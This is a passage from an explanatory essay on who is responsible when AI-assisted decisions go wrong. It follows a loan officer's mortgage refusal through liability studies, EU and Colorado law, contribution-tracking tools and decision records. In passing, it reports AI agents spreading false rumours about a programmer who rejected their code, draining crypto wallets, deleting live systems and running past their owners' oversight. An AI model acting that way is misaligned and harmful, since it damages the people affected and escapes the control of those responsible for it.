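| Scaled up across all three | $47,000 | $88,000 |
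| To the author and the editor | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The author could therefore lose $25,000 because of where a juror moved the AI's share of the blame, and joint and several liability would reduce that loss to $15,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. The rule protects victims when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victims themselves. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame moved to the victims but not to the user.

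Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. They taught some participants a rule with a cut-off and showed them a live calculation of who would pay what. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only rules without a cut-off. Combining the rules gave a small but statistically significant shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victims' favour.

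Those who crossed the cut-off for compensation never mentioned the money. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the compensation, and called it "a small adjustment". Real jurors also deliberate together, so one member who understands the cut-off could persuade the rest.

Ruth has some protection that the editor lacks. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, so the bank would normally also have to pay for any fault a jury assigned to Ruth. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the company would likewise be liable for the system's entire share. For now, Ruth may lose her job or reputation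 when blame shifts to her from the model, while a shift of blame to the nurse costs the nurse money.

### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

Professionals who work with AI also have to consider how a jury would judge their decisions. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* explains that participants read about a brain bleed and a case of lung cancer. For each case, they were asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care and answered yes or no.

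The radiologist made the same mistake every time, while the researchers varied what the AI had found and what jurors knew about its errors. The table gives the percentage of jurors who sided with the patient, with most figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
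| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and jurors knew that half its alerts were false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked worse after disagreeing with a correct AI, but agreeing with a mistaken one gave no clear protection. In the cancer case, 65.2% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, almost the same share as when the AI also missed the cancer.

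Jurors can reasonably expect a radiologist to take an alert seriously, but if half the alerts are false, rejecting one is often the right decision, and jurors who don't know the error rate can't take this into account. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to accept an alert that seems wrong, and the patient may then have unnecessary tests. When the AI gives an all-clear, agreeing with it offers little legal protection, so the same fear may lead the radiologist to override it and order another scan.

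Both pressures encourage more testing. That may partly reflect the choice of cases, since every patient in the experiment had an illness that the radiologist missed. The results don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alert and sent a healthy patient for surgery.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again after the AI flagged it. The second reading led to the same wrong answer but made the radiologist look more careful. A second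 reading also takes time, which a busy hospital may not have.

These findings should worry Ruth. Following the model may protect her from her supervisor, but her refusal of the nurse resembles the cases where the AI and the radiologist made the same mistake. In those cases, the AI's agreement did little to help the radiologist.

### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union regulates how companies make such decisions as well as who pays when they go wrong. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step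 in and can contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to exclude the nurse's case, because Ruth clicked the button. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. Someone refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, how it calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret and said that the lender had made the decision.

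The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had only supplied a number, while the lender could not explain a number it hadn't calculated. If loan officers at a European bank nearly always followed the model, the nurse could use this reasoning to argue that their approval changed nothing. But the judgment doesn't settle how much independent thought from Ruth would be enough, and it concerned an outside agency rather than a model that a bank runs itself.

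The EU's AI Act adds rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. Article 14 requires providers, such as the vendor, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the bank, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that gave Ruth twelve minutes per file and made her get a signature for every override would struggle to argue that she had enough authority and support.

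Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Ruth's model might be exempt even then. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could keep an old model outside the rules by avoiding significant design changes. Some other duties already apply, including one to help staff learn about AI. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) suggests role-specific training and internal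 guidance as ways to meet this duty.

New EU product liability rules apply to AI products released after 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these rules treat software as a product and don't require the victim to prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a wrongly refused mortgage.

### Colorado's rules for developers and deployers

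Colorado avoids the problem with "solely" by covering decisions that software materially influenced. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) counts any score or recommendation that plays more than a trivial part and affects the outcome, even if a person decides. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas including lending, employment and housing.

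If Ruth's bank were in Colorado, it would have to tell the nurse within 30 days what it had decided and what role the model had played. The nurse could then ask for a human review, which the bank would have to offer as far as was "commercially reasonable". The reviewer would need authority to change the decision and would have to consider the available primary evidence, such as the nurse's payslips. The reviewer also could not simply default to the model's output. Ruth's original check would probably not meet these requirements.

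The nurse could also ask the bank to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right doesn't cover predictions or scores. She could have the bank's file changed if it wrongly recorded a break in her employment. But if the file correctly recorded parental leave and the model treated that leave as a break, the bank might reply that she was objecting to the score.

In a lawsuit over unlawful discrimination, the law also requires the court to divide fault between the vendor (the "developer") and the bank (the "deployer") according to how much each contributed to the violation. The vendor is liable only if the bank used the model as the vendor intended, marketed or configured it. If the vendor sold the model for mortgage decisions and the model's treatment of leave unlawfully discriminated against women, the vendor could bear much of the fault. If the vendor had sold the model only for credit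 card decisions, the bank alone would generally be liable.

Colorado voids any contract term that would protect a vendor or a bank from paying for its own part in this kind of discrimination, although either can still buy insurance. A company also can't defend itself by saying that it used an automated system.

These rules on dividing fault apply only to discrimination. If the model's mistake had nothing to do with sex, race or another protected characteristic, the nurse would need a different legal claim. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summary, the law gives people no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces the duties on notice and review, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Most health insurers are exempt from those duties, so the duties would do little for a patient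 whose insurer relied on a program like nH Predict.

### Dogs, wolves and AI agents

Fault can be divided between a developer and a deployer only if someone can identify them. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, worries about AI agents that nobody seems to control. He has been studying how England's medieval Charter of the Forest dealt with dogs, wolves and foxes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he proposes sorting agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party.

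| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but Weinstock says someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. He imagines thousands of AI agents giving one another instructions until no one can trace a harm to the person who started it. He also describes agents that keep running after their owners have forgotten them, like stray dogs.

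He suggests treating agents differently according to their class. A bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner, while a shop could let agents browse but not buy. This would give people a reason to identify their agents before anything goes wrong.

The comparison with wolves has a weakness, because people make AI agents. Common law has long held people who keep wild animals strictly liable for the harm the animals do. A company that releases an agent it can't control looks more like someone who has let a pet wolf escape than like a villager living near a forest. When nobody can trace the agent, someone may still be responsible, but the victim lacks the evidence to show who.

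Weinstock also raises the idea of giving some AI systems a limited legal status, like a corporation's, so that people could sue them. This would help only if the system had money or insurance. In the manuscript case, the AI's 15% of the $100,000 loss could no longer be shifted to anyone else. But if each party paid only its own share and the AI had nothing, the author would still lose $15,000, and the company would have one more party to blame.

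### A duty to explain without the evidence

Even when a company is clearly responsible under the law, it may not know what happened. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), describe an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data, software and human steps, often controlled by different organisations. The company that has to explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

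They point out that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. The vendor may also have updated the model since. If the nurse complained in September, the bank might rerun her application and get an approval. Without a record of the April version, nobody could tell whether the vendor had fixed the mistake or Ruth had entered something wrongly.

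Colorado addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to tell deployers about a system's limitations and material updates, and to keep version records for at least three years. But developers can withhold trade secrets if they tell the deployer they are doing so. The bank has to pass on only the details of the model and its data that the vendor has supplied. The nurse could therefore receive a notice that meets every legal requirement and still not learn that her parental leave was the reason.

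Missing evidence hurts the side that has to prove its case. In an ordinary negligence claim, the nurse must show that somebody was careless, so a gap in the records helps the bank and the vendor. If the law instead required the bank to show that it had a sound reason for refusing her, the gap would hurt the bank, which would then have good reason to demand better records from the vendor before buying the model.

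## How can a record show what the person and the AI each did?

Even if the bank had kept the April version of its model, it would have no record of what Ruth added to the nurse's refusal. Methods for recording who did what range from a short statement written afterwards to a software log of every step. The short statements rely on people admitting that they used AI, which can reduce the credit they get. The detailed logs rely less on honesty, but they involve monitoring workers more closely, and researchers have hardly tested them on real people.

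### Three questions from IBM

A contribution statement records what the person and the AI each added to a piece of work. IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit, described in IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, is a questionnaire that generates one. Its questions cover how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The format borrows from Creative Commons licences, standard labels that show how people may reuse a photo or text found online.

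Suppose Ruth writes a guide for mortgage applicants with some help from a chatbot. A statement that answers the three questions might read, "Ruth did most of the work. AI suggested the order of the topics and corrected the grammar. Ruth reviewed and approved the final text." This is more useful than "made with AI" because readers learn that the advice came from Ruth.

A similar statement for the nurse's refusal might be: "AI assessed the application and recommended refusal. A loan officer reviewed and approved the decision." The bank could defend every word, but "reviewed" can mean a careful reading or a single click, so the nurse still wouldn't know whether Ruth had looked at the payslips.

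The toolkit also relies on people to report their AI use honestly, and the AI penalty gives them a reason to understate it. Software developers at IBM were supposed to tag code they had written with an AI assistant, but many were reluctant, and some said they would be embarrassed if their peers knew. Justin Weisz, one of the toolkit's creators, hopes people will be more open if they can show exactly what they did themselves, but the trust experiments suggest that such details may not be enough to protect them. The toolkit's creators labelled their own research paper "No AI", which is the easiest statement to make because it carries no AI penalty.

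Even honest people may not know how much they and the AI each contributed. For *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, He and Do interviewed 12 people who worked on AI products at a multinational company. One imagined working out how the ideas connected and then having AI write all of the text. Another had asked AI for a chart, then for labels, then for a closer view, and wondered whether those instructions counted as a contribution.

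Software can avoid some of these problems by marking contributions as they happen. One of the products used coloured dots to show whether an entry had been filled in automatically by the AI, still needed human review, or had been approved by a person. But the dots appeared only in drafts, because the designers didn't want to clutter the published table. Most readers would probably prefer the table without dots, but someone investigating a mistake would want to see them. Users of another tool wanted to see the name of the last person who had reviewed an entry, so that they could ask that person about it. The nurse might find such a name more useful than a percentage.

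### Co-author lines and sign-offs in software

Programmers attach a short message to each change they make to shared code, and can end it with lines crediting other people. A co-author line credits someone with helping write the change, and some AI coding tools add one naming themselves.

In 2025, Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), used a "Co-developed-by" line to disclose an AI's help. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, another developer replied that "Assisted-by" would be more appropriate. The kernel project later adopted that wording in its rules.

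Developers also add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify this. The person submitting the code must also review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it.

A developer can sign off on a change without having written any of it, and makes the same promise whether AI wrote all of the code or none. The sign-off identifies a person who will answer for the change, while a co-author or "Assisted-by" line gives information about how it was made.

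Experience with the Linux kernel suggests that sign-offs are much easier to enforce than credit for AI. Developers were at first asked to name the AI tool and model version in a tag. Brauner (2026) shortened this to "LLM" (large language model) in a July 2026 patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, arguing that the names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Ryabitsev (2026), replying on the kernel's mailing list, suggested adding what the AI had done, such as design or tests, which would have turned the tag into a one-line contribution statement.

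Three months later, the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the changes in one development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some people had never read the rule, and others kept quiet about using AI partly because they feared a backlash.

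When few people use a tag, its absence is also hard to interpret. If AI had helped with half of all the changes, a reviewer who treated the untagged ones as purely human work would be wrong about 44% of the time. By contrast, a maintainer can see at once that a sign-off is missing and refuse the change.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that a disclosure rule is worth having even if some people break it, because it makes the project's expectations clear to everyone. This is a reasonable defence of rules in general, but if only honest people follow the rule, the whole burden of disclosure falls on them.

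Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he cares whether contributors understand their code, not which tools they use. That same month, he described a set of changes in which an AI assistant, under his direction, had done the code, the tests, the review and the first draft of the text. Such a description is far more informative than a tag, but a newcomer would risk much more by writing one than Torvalds does.

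### Why AI can't be an author

Academic publishers also distinguish between helping with a paper and being responsible for it. He and Do note that many journals and publishers require researchers to acknowledge AI use, typically in the methods section or acknowledgements, but don't accept AI as an author.

The usual reason is that an author has to answer for the work, which includes correcting mistakes, responding to critics and cooperating if anyone suspects fraud. A language model could draft a reply to a critic, but it can't take responsibility for it or agree to retract the paper.

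Most major journals also ask each co-author to list what they did, using a standard set of roles called CRediT. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out that CRediT was made for human contributors. AI could therefore do most of the analysis for a paper and appear in neither the author list nor the list of roles. The author list would still serve its main purpose of identifying who answers for the paper, but it wouldn't reliably show who did the work.

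*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that science will eventually have to decide when AI systems deserve credit. That would require a record of the prompts, the intermediate ideas, the AI's output and the points where people stepped in. Without one, it may be impossible to tell an AI's discovery from a human discovery that an AI has reworded.

Even a very good record may start too late. For example, a complete log of the OpenAI agents' work on the Navier–Stokes equations might not show what the company had heard before the work began.

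### Tracing who shaped the goal

A student might write every word of an essay whose main argument came from a chatbot. Another might decide every point and use the chatbot only for the wording. Software that looks for AI-written text would flag the second student, although the first relied more on AI for the thinking.

CoTrace is a method for telling these cases apart by analysing the conversation instead of the finished text. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, a different team from the one that studied workers' pay, had AI models carry out the analysis in four steps:

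1. A model breaks the conversation into small actions, such as making a request or writing a paragraph. It labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. It divides the goal into requirements, which are conditions that someone could check with a yes or no. It also records which action created, changed or cancelled each requirement.
3. It looks for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. A direct connection scores 4 or 5 points, an indirect one scores 1 to 3, and an unrelated action scores nothing. The action that introduces a requirement gets 5.
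4. The program adds up the points for the person and the AI, keeping the points for shaping the goal separate from the points for carrying it out.

In symbols, the contribution of party p to requirement r in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where I(a → r) is the influence score of action a, and the sum covers all of that party's actions in that role. Adding the results for every requirement gives the party's total for the whole task.

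Suppose Ruth has a chatbot write the whole guide for mortgage applicants. Their conversation produces three requirements. The table shows points for shaping those requirements, and the numbers are made up for this example.

| Requirement | How it came about | Ruth | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guide fits on one page | Ruth asks for this | 5 | 0 |
| It tells parents returning from leave to attach a letter from their employer | The AI suggests covering parental leave, and Ruth then asks for the letter | 5 | 3 |
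| It lists the documents in a table | Ruth wants something "easy to follow", and the AI proposes a table | 2 | 5 |
| Total | | 12 | 8 |

The AI wrote all the text but gets 8 of the 20 points, or 40% of the goal-shaping. If only the actions that introduced a requirement counted, its share would be a third. Including indirect influence gives the AI some credit for bringing up parental leave, which Ruth might otherwise have forgotten.

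The 40% depends partly on how the model divided the task into requirements. If it had counted the table and a column for deadlines as two requirements, each with the same points, the AI's share would rise to 48%. The scoring also gives the table as much weight as the employer's letter, although the letter could determine whether someone gets a mortgage.

### What the conversations showed

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, but nearly all of the work of carrying out the goals. They rarely set the overall aim and contributed more to the detailed requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

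These shares depend heavily on how people give instructions. In simulated conversations, where AI models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from about 31% to 70% when the user was vague. A worker who wanted more credit could therefore dictate details that the AI would have got right anyway. That might not improve the work, since the number of requirements in the simulations barely correlated with the quality of the result.

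CoTrace can also miss decisions, because it counts only requirements that someone states. Simulated assistants contributed directly to 24.5% of the requirements when they could act without sending a message first, and to 42.9% when they had to write something before every action. Kim and colleagues conclude that having to communicate gives an AI more opportunity to shape the goal. But the quieter assistants may have made just as many choices without announcing them. At Ruth's bank, the most important choice, to treat parental leave as a break in employment, would not appear in any conversation about the nurse's application.

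Using AI models as judges adds uncertainty. When people checked samples of the analysis, they found each of its main parts more than 90% accurate, but errors can build up across parts. If three parts were each 90% accurate and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. That may be good enough to help someone reflect on how they use AI, but it is a weak basis for deciding their pay or grade.

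### Seeing the analysis

Kim and colleagues also tested whether CoTrace changes how people see their own contribution. Ten people planned a trip with an AI, rated each side's contribution from 1 to 5, and rated it again after seeing the analysis.

Participants' ratings of how much of the work they had carried out themselves fell by an average of 1.8 points, a large drop on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. This is the shift of nearly 2 points that the paper's summary highlights. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goal rose by an average of only 0.2 points. Individual goal-shaping ratings changed by an average of 1 point, some up and some down.

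Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice something new. One realised they had agreed with the final plan without making the "micro decisions" behind it. Ruth might react similarly to a log of her afternoon.

The results don't show that the second ratings were more accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants had just seen CoTrace's scores and may have moved their own answers towards them. The study also had no comparison group that only reread the conversation, and rereading might have changed people's minds just as much. All ten participants were regular AI users doing a familiar task.

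### A ledger that reveals changes

CoTrace needs an accurate log to analyse. If anyone can edit the log, a worker could delete an embarrassing prompt, or a manager could add a record of a review that never happened.

In *CreditMap*, Bansal and Gangwani present a ledger that makes such changes detectable. Their software automatically records exchanges with an AI model and sorts contributions into nine roles designed for work with AI. It builds on PROV, a general standard for recording which people or systems did what to produce something.

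Each entry in the ledger has a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry's contents. Changing even one word changes the hash. Each new entry also includes the hash of the one before it. If someone later edits entry 12 to credit Ruth with the AI's suggestion to cover parental leave, the hash of entry 12 will no longer match the copy in entry 13.

Someone who controlled the whole ledger could still edit entry 12 and recalculate every later hash, unless an outsider had kept a copy of the latest hash. A hash also can't show whether an entry was true to begin with. If Ruth's colleague pastes an application into a chatbot on his own phone and types the answer into the bank's system, the ledger will preserve a misleading record.

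Bansal and Gangwani tested CreditMap in three ways. Across 45 recorded sessions, it captured an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 for CRediT. The difference isn't surprising, because they designed CreditMap's roles for this kind of work.

The second, more informative test used 250 questions with known answers about who had done what. The full ledger was enough to answer 94% of them correctly. The roles alone were enough for 68%, and adding a timeline raised this to only 72%, so most of the improvement came from the more detailed information in the full ledger. CRediT was enough for 18%, and a statement of whether someone had used AI was enough for none, because it doesn't record who did what.

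In the third test, AI models acted as research reviewers. They rated the credit 3.31 standard deviations fairer with CreditMap, and trust rose by 0.55. The difference in fairness is enormous for psychology, and may reflect how the AI models use rating scales more than how people would react. With human judges, a ledger that lists every use of AI could lower trust instead.

### Who gets to read the log

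A more complete log makes it easier to monitor the people whose work it records. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a research system that routes everything people and AI do through a central hub. A permanent ledger records who created, refined, proposed or approved each item, and when. This would make it easy to trace an idea to its source, but it would also preserve every bad idea and abandoned draft under somebody's name.

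At Ruth's bank, a log like this might show that she had the nurse's payslips open for eight seconds. She could use it to argue that forty files a day left no time for more. Her manager could use the same figure as evidence that she was careless, or use the log to rank officers by how often they disagreed with the model. If staff expect to be judged this way, they may open documents they don't read to make the log look better. Kim and colleagues recommend analysing conversations only with the user's consent, but an employee may not feel free to refuse.

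One alternative is a selective record. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a short report on a finished collaboration, with quotations from the moments that changed its direction. The report counts the times the person corrected the AI and the times the AI corrected the person. It can also reveal mistakes that the finished work would hide, such as an AI running an experiment before anyone had agreed on the design.

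The person decides in advance how much private material the report may include. This protects ideas they shared in confidence, but it could let them leave out something a critic would want to see. A worker's own summary may be enough for sharing credit among colleagues who trust each other. An investigator would need the full log for a complaint like the nurse's. The bank could keep the full log closed to Ruth's managers until a customer complained.

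### The same log, graded 0 and 100

People can accept the same record and still disagree about what should follow from it. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and look at how two students had used AI for an assignment. Using CoTrace, the graders formed broadly similar views of what the AI had done. But one gave the first student a 0, while the other kept the original score of 100. They disagreed about how much help is acceptable, which no analysis of the conversation could settle.

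The same applies to harm. Suppose a log of the nurse's application attributed 95% of the work to the model and 5% to Ruth. The bank could argue that Ruth is fully responsible because she approved the refusal, just as a kernel developer answers for every line the AI wrote. Ruth could argue that her 5% shows how little she had to do with it. The strength of both arguments depends on what Ruth's approval was supposed to mean and whether she had enough time and authority to withhold it, not on the percentages.

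The log would also leave out the head of lending, who had the most power to put things right. He did none of the work on the nurse's file, so his share would be zero, even though he chose the model, set the cut-off and decided how many files Ruth had to get through that day.

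## How can a person be made the real owner of a decision?

To own a decision, a person needs the authority, the information and the time to decide otherwise. Recording who did the work doesn't make anyone the owner. Most proposals supply one of the three requirements and assume the other two. One experiment gives some support to making people write down their own reasons, but much research counts against the most common measure, having a human approve whatever the software recommends.

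### One name or the whole system

Most of the experts whom *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group polled in September 2026 agreed that governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers. The percentages in SmarterArticles imply that five of the 29 disagreed and three were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the failure as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance will fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes are low. These are informed opinions and don't show how companies that follow either view have fared.

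Two of the recommendations in the article about the poll are in tension. One is "Name a human accountable for every decision", on the grounds that courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. The other is to govern the whole system, so that the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would be used for are also responsible.

SmarterArticles calls both recommendations sensible but points out that naming a person is far easier. Ruth's bank could type her name into a form this afternoon, while getting the vendor to accept some responsibility for how the model treats parental leave would take lawyers and several months. A company that adopts both recommendations may therefore carry out only the first.

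Management writers disagree about whether it matters more to share ownership or to assign it to particular roles. LSI says that councils help people to agree, but that accountability usually improves when particular roles carry it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* prefers to "distribute ownership, not blame" through steering committees, incident review panels and systems for tracing decisions. It warns that unvoiced objections often matter as much as actual mistakes. AIhub presents a good argument for looking past the last person involved. An agent can delete a company's live systems only because people set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

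Separating the decisions that led to the rejection of the nurse's application removes much of the tension. Someone chose the model, someone set the cut-off, someone fixed the number of files per officer, and Ruth declined the application. Each decision can have one owner, and Ruth should be named as the owner of only the last.

This also makes the first recommendation workable for AI agents, which can make thousands of decisions an hour, too many for anyone to meaningfully own each one. In *Who gets the blame?*, the commentator andreisavine suggests attaching a named person and a logged sign-off to each class of decision. For example, the head of lending could own every refusal based on employment history, whoever clicks the button.

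### A decision record for the nurse's mortgage

A decision record, unlike a contribution statement, shows who made the decision, with what authority and why. If Ruth had filled one in honestly in April, it might have looked like this.

| Entry | The nurse's application |
|---|---|
| Decision | Mortgage refused |
| Owner of this decision | Ruth, loan officer |
| Owner of the model and the cut-off | Head of lending |
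| Ruth's authority | Can overrule the model with a written reason and a supervisor's signature |
| Ruth's view before seeing the score | Approve: steady pay before and after parental leave |
| Model's recommendation | Refuse: break in employment (April version) |
| Reason for the final decision | Followed the score, no time to get an override signed |
| Time spent on the file | Nine minutes |
| Where the customer can object | Head of lending, who must reply within 14 days |

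The fault is easy to spot here because Ruth's first view contradicts her final decision, and her reason for changing her mind has nothing to do with the nurse. Readers of the record can also see who can fix the model, which they couldn't have learned from Ruth's click.

Few employees would write "no time to get an override signed" under their own name unless the bank treated the entry as a warning about the queue. If the bank reprimanded the first officer who wrote this, the rest would start writing "score consistent with file", and the records would become worthless.

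### Seventy-two seconds a file

Suppose the bank raises Ruth's load from 40 files a day to 400 because its officers agree with the model so often. In an eight-hour day, that leaves her 72 seconds for each file.

Suppose also that reading a file properly takes ten minutes and approving one unread takes ten seconds. (All these numbers are invented.) In a day, Ruth could read at most 42 files and approve the other 358 unread. All 400 would carry her signature, but only about one applicant in ten would have had a real review, and nobody could tell from the record which ones.

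Even with forty files a day, Ruth has little time to correct the model. Reading them all takes 400 minutes of a 480-minute day, and if each override takes another 20 minutes, she has time for four. If the model gets five files wrong, she won't have time to correct them all that day, even if she spots every mistake.

Before a bank names someone as the owner of a decision, it can calculate how much time that person will have for each case. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, uses the term "accountability theater" for review by someone without the time, training or authority to challenge the AI. Review time alone doesn't show whether someone checked a case properly, since an obvious case needs only a quick look and a slow reader may not be paying attention. But some reviews are too short to be real, because no one can check a year of payslips and bank statements in 72 seconds.

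To be honest about who decides on 400 files, the bank must either employ ten officers instead of one or admit that the model decides and make the head of lending answer for the results. Some executives prefer the second option. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* quotes Shadman Zafar, who runs a credit investment firm, calling the human in the loop "the French fries of AI governance", a comfort food that lets companies avoid designing proper controls. On this view, people should manage the logic behind the decisions instead of checking each one.

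The bank still has a legal reason to keep Ruth clicking, because keeping a token human is an inexpensive way to try to avoid rules on decisions made "solely" by a machine.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The bank could hide the score until Ruth has recorded her own view. This would address automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), decades of studies have found this bias in experts as readily as in novices.

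A recorded first view would also show the bank how often a reviewer gives way to the model, which it can't learn from overrides. If Ruth handles 800 files in a month and overrules the model on six, the bank sees 99% agreement. But if her first view differed from the model's on 80 of those files, she gave way on 74 of them, or more than nine times out of ten when she disagreed. Some of those changes of mind may have been right, because the model may have detected something she had missed, but the bank would know which 74 files to review.

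People who make their own judgment first can still accept bad advice. In Shaowei Ren's experiment, every student who used ChatGPT answered first, and those who did not do the reflection exercise still accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. The experiment had no group that saw the advice straight away, so answering first may have helped a little. A bank could test this by randomly assigning half its officers to see the score only after recording a view, and planting some files with known mistakes in both queues.

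It may do more for how other people judge Ruth. In the follow-up experiment on radiologists, mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, even though that radiologist still missed the bleed. A bank might therefore adopt the practice because it looks good in court and never check whether it improves lending.

However, someone who has committed to a view may defend it against good advice. If Ruth's first impressions are less accurate than the model's score, hiding the score could lead to more bad loans and more wrongful refusals.

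### A written reason either way

If the bank asked for a reason for every decision, not only for overrides, agreeing would no longer be the easy option. The recorded reasons would also help with the nurse's complaint, because somebody could read why the bank had refused her.

The best support for this comes from Ren's reflection exercise, which made students much less likely to accept wrong advice. But the exercise combined three prompts, so the written reason may account for only part of the effect. At 18 seconds a file, the exercise would also take Ruth two hours on a 400-file day, not counting the time she spends reading.

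Written reasons are easy to fake. An officer can paste the same sentence into every file, or ask a chatbot to write forty different ones, which is harder to detect and no more informative. A short conversation about three files picked at random would be harder to fake, since Ruth would have to explain each decision to someone who had the payslips in front of them.

Extra steps can backfire in other ways. Akira Bell, the chief information officer at the research company Mathematica, told the panel covered by TechTarget that staff saw governance as an obstacle and worked around it. She said these workarounds "were the things that kept me up at night." Mathematica responded by presenting its rules as a way to help people use AI. This is one company's experience, but it matches that of the Adidas engineers who stopped using AI when they had to attribute its contributions.

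One way to limit the burden is to reserve it for the cases that need it. LSI suggests spot checks where the possible damage is limited and reversible, and a human decision where the damage is serious or hard to put right. The nurse lost the flat, so a mortgage refusal calls for a human decision. LSI also describes sending cases to a person when the AI's confidence is low or the risk score is high. But a confidence threshold misses high-confidence mistakes, so it wouldn't have helped the nurse if the model had high confidence in its finding that she had a break in her employment.

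### Exceptions and the power to stop

Ruth wondered about the payslips, but the override form was the only place she could raise the question. An exception route would let her mark the file "model has misread the leave", which would pause the refusal and send the question to someone who could change the model.

The workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted something like an exception route. According to SmarterArticles, they also needed explanations they could pass on to customers, including what the customer could have done differently to get another result. The interviews are good evidence of the need, but they don't show that an exception route would correct many mistakes.

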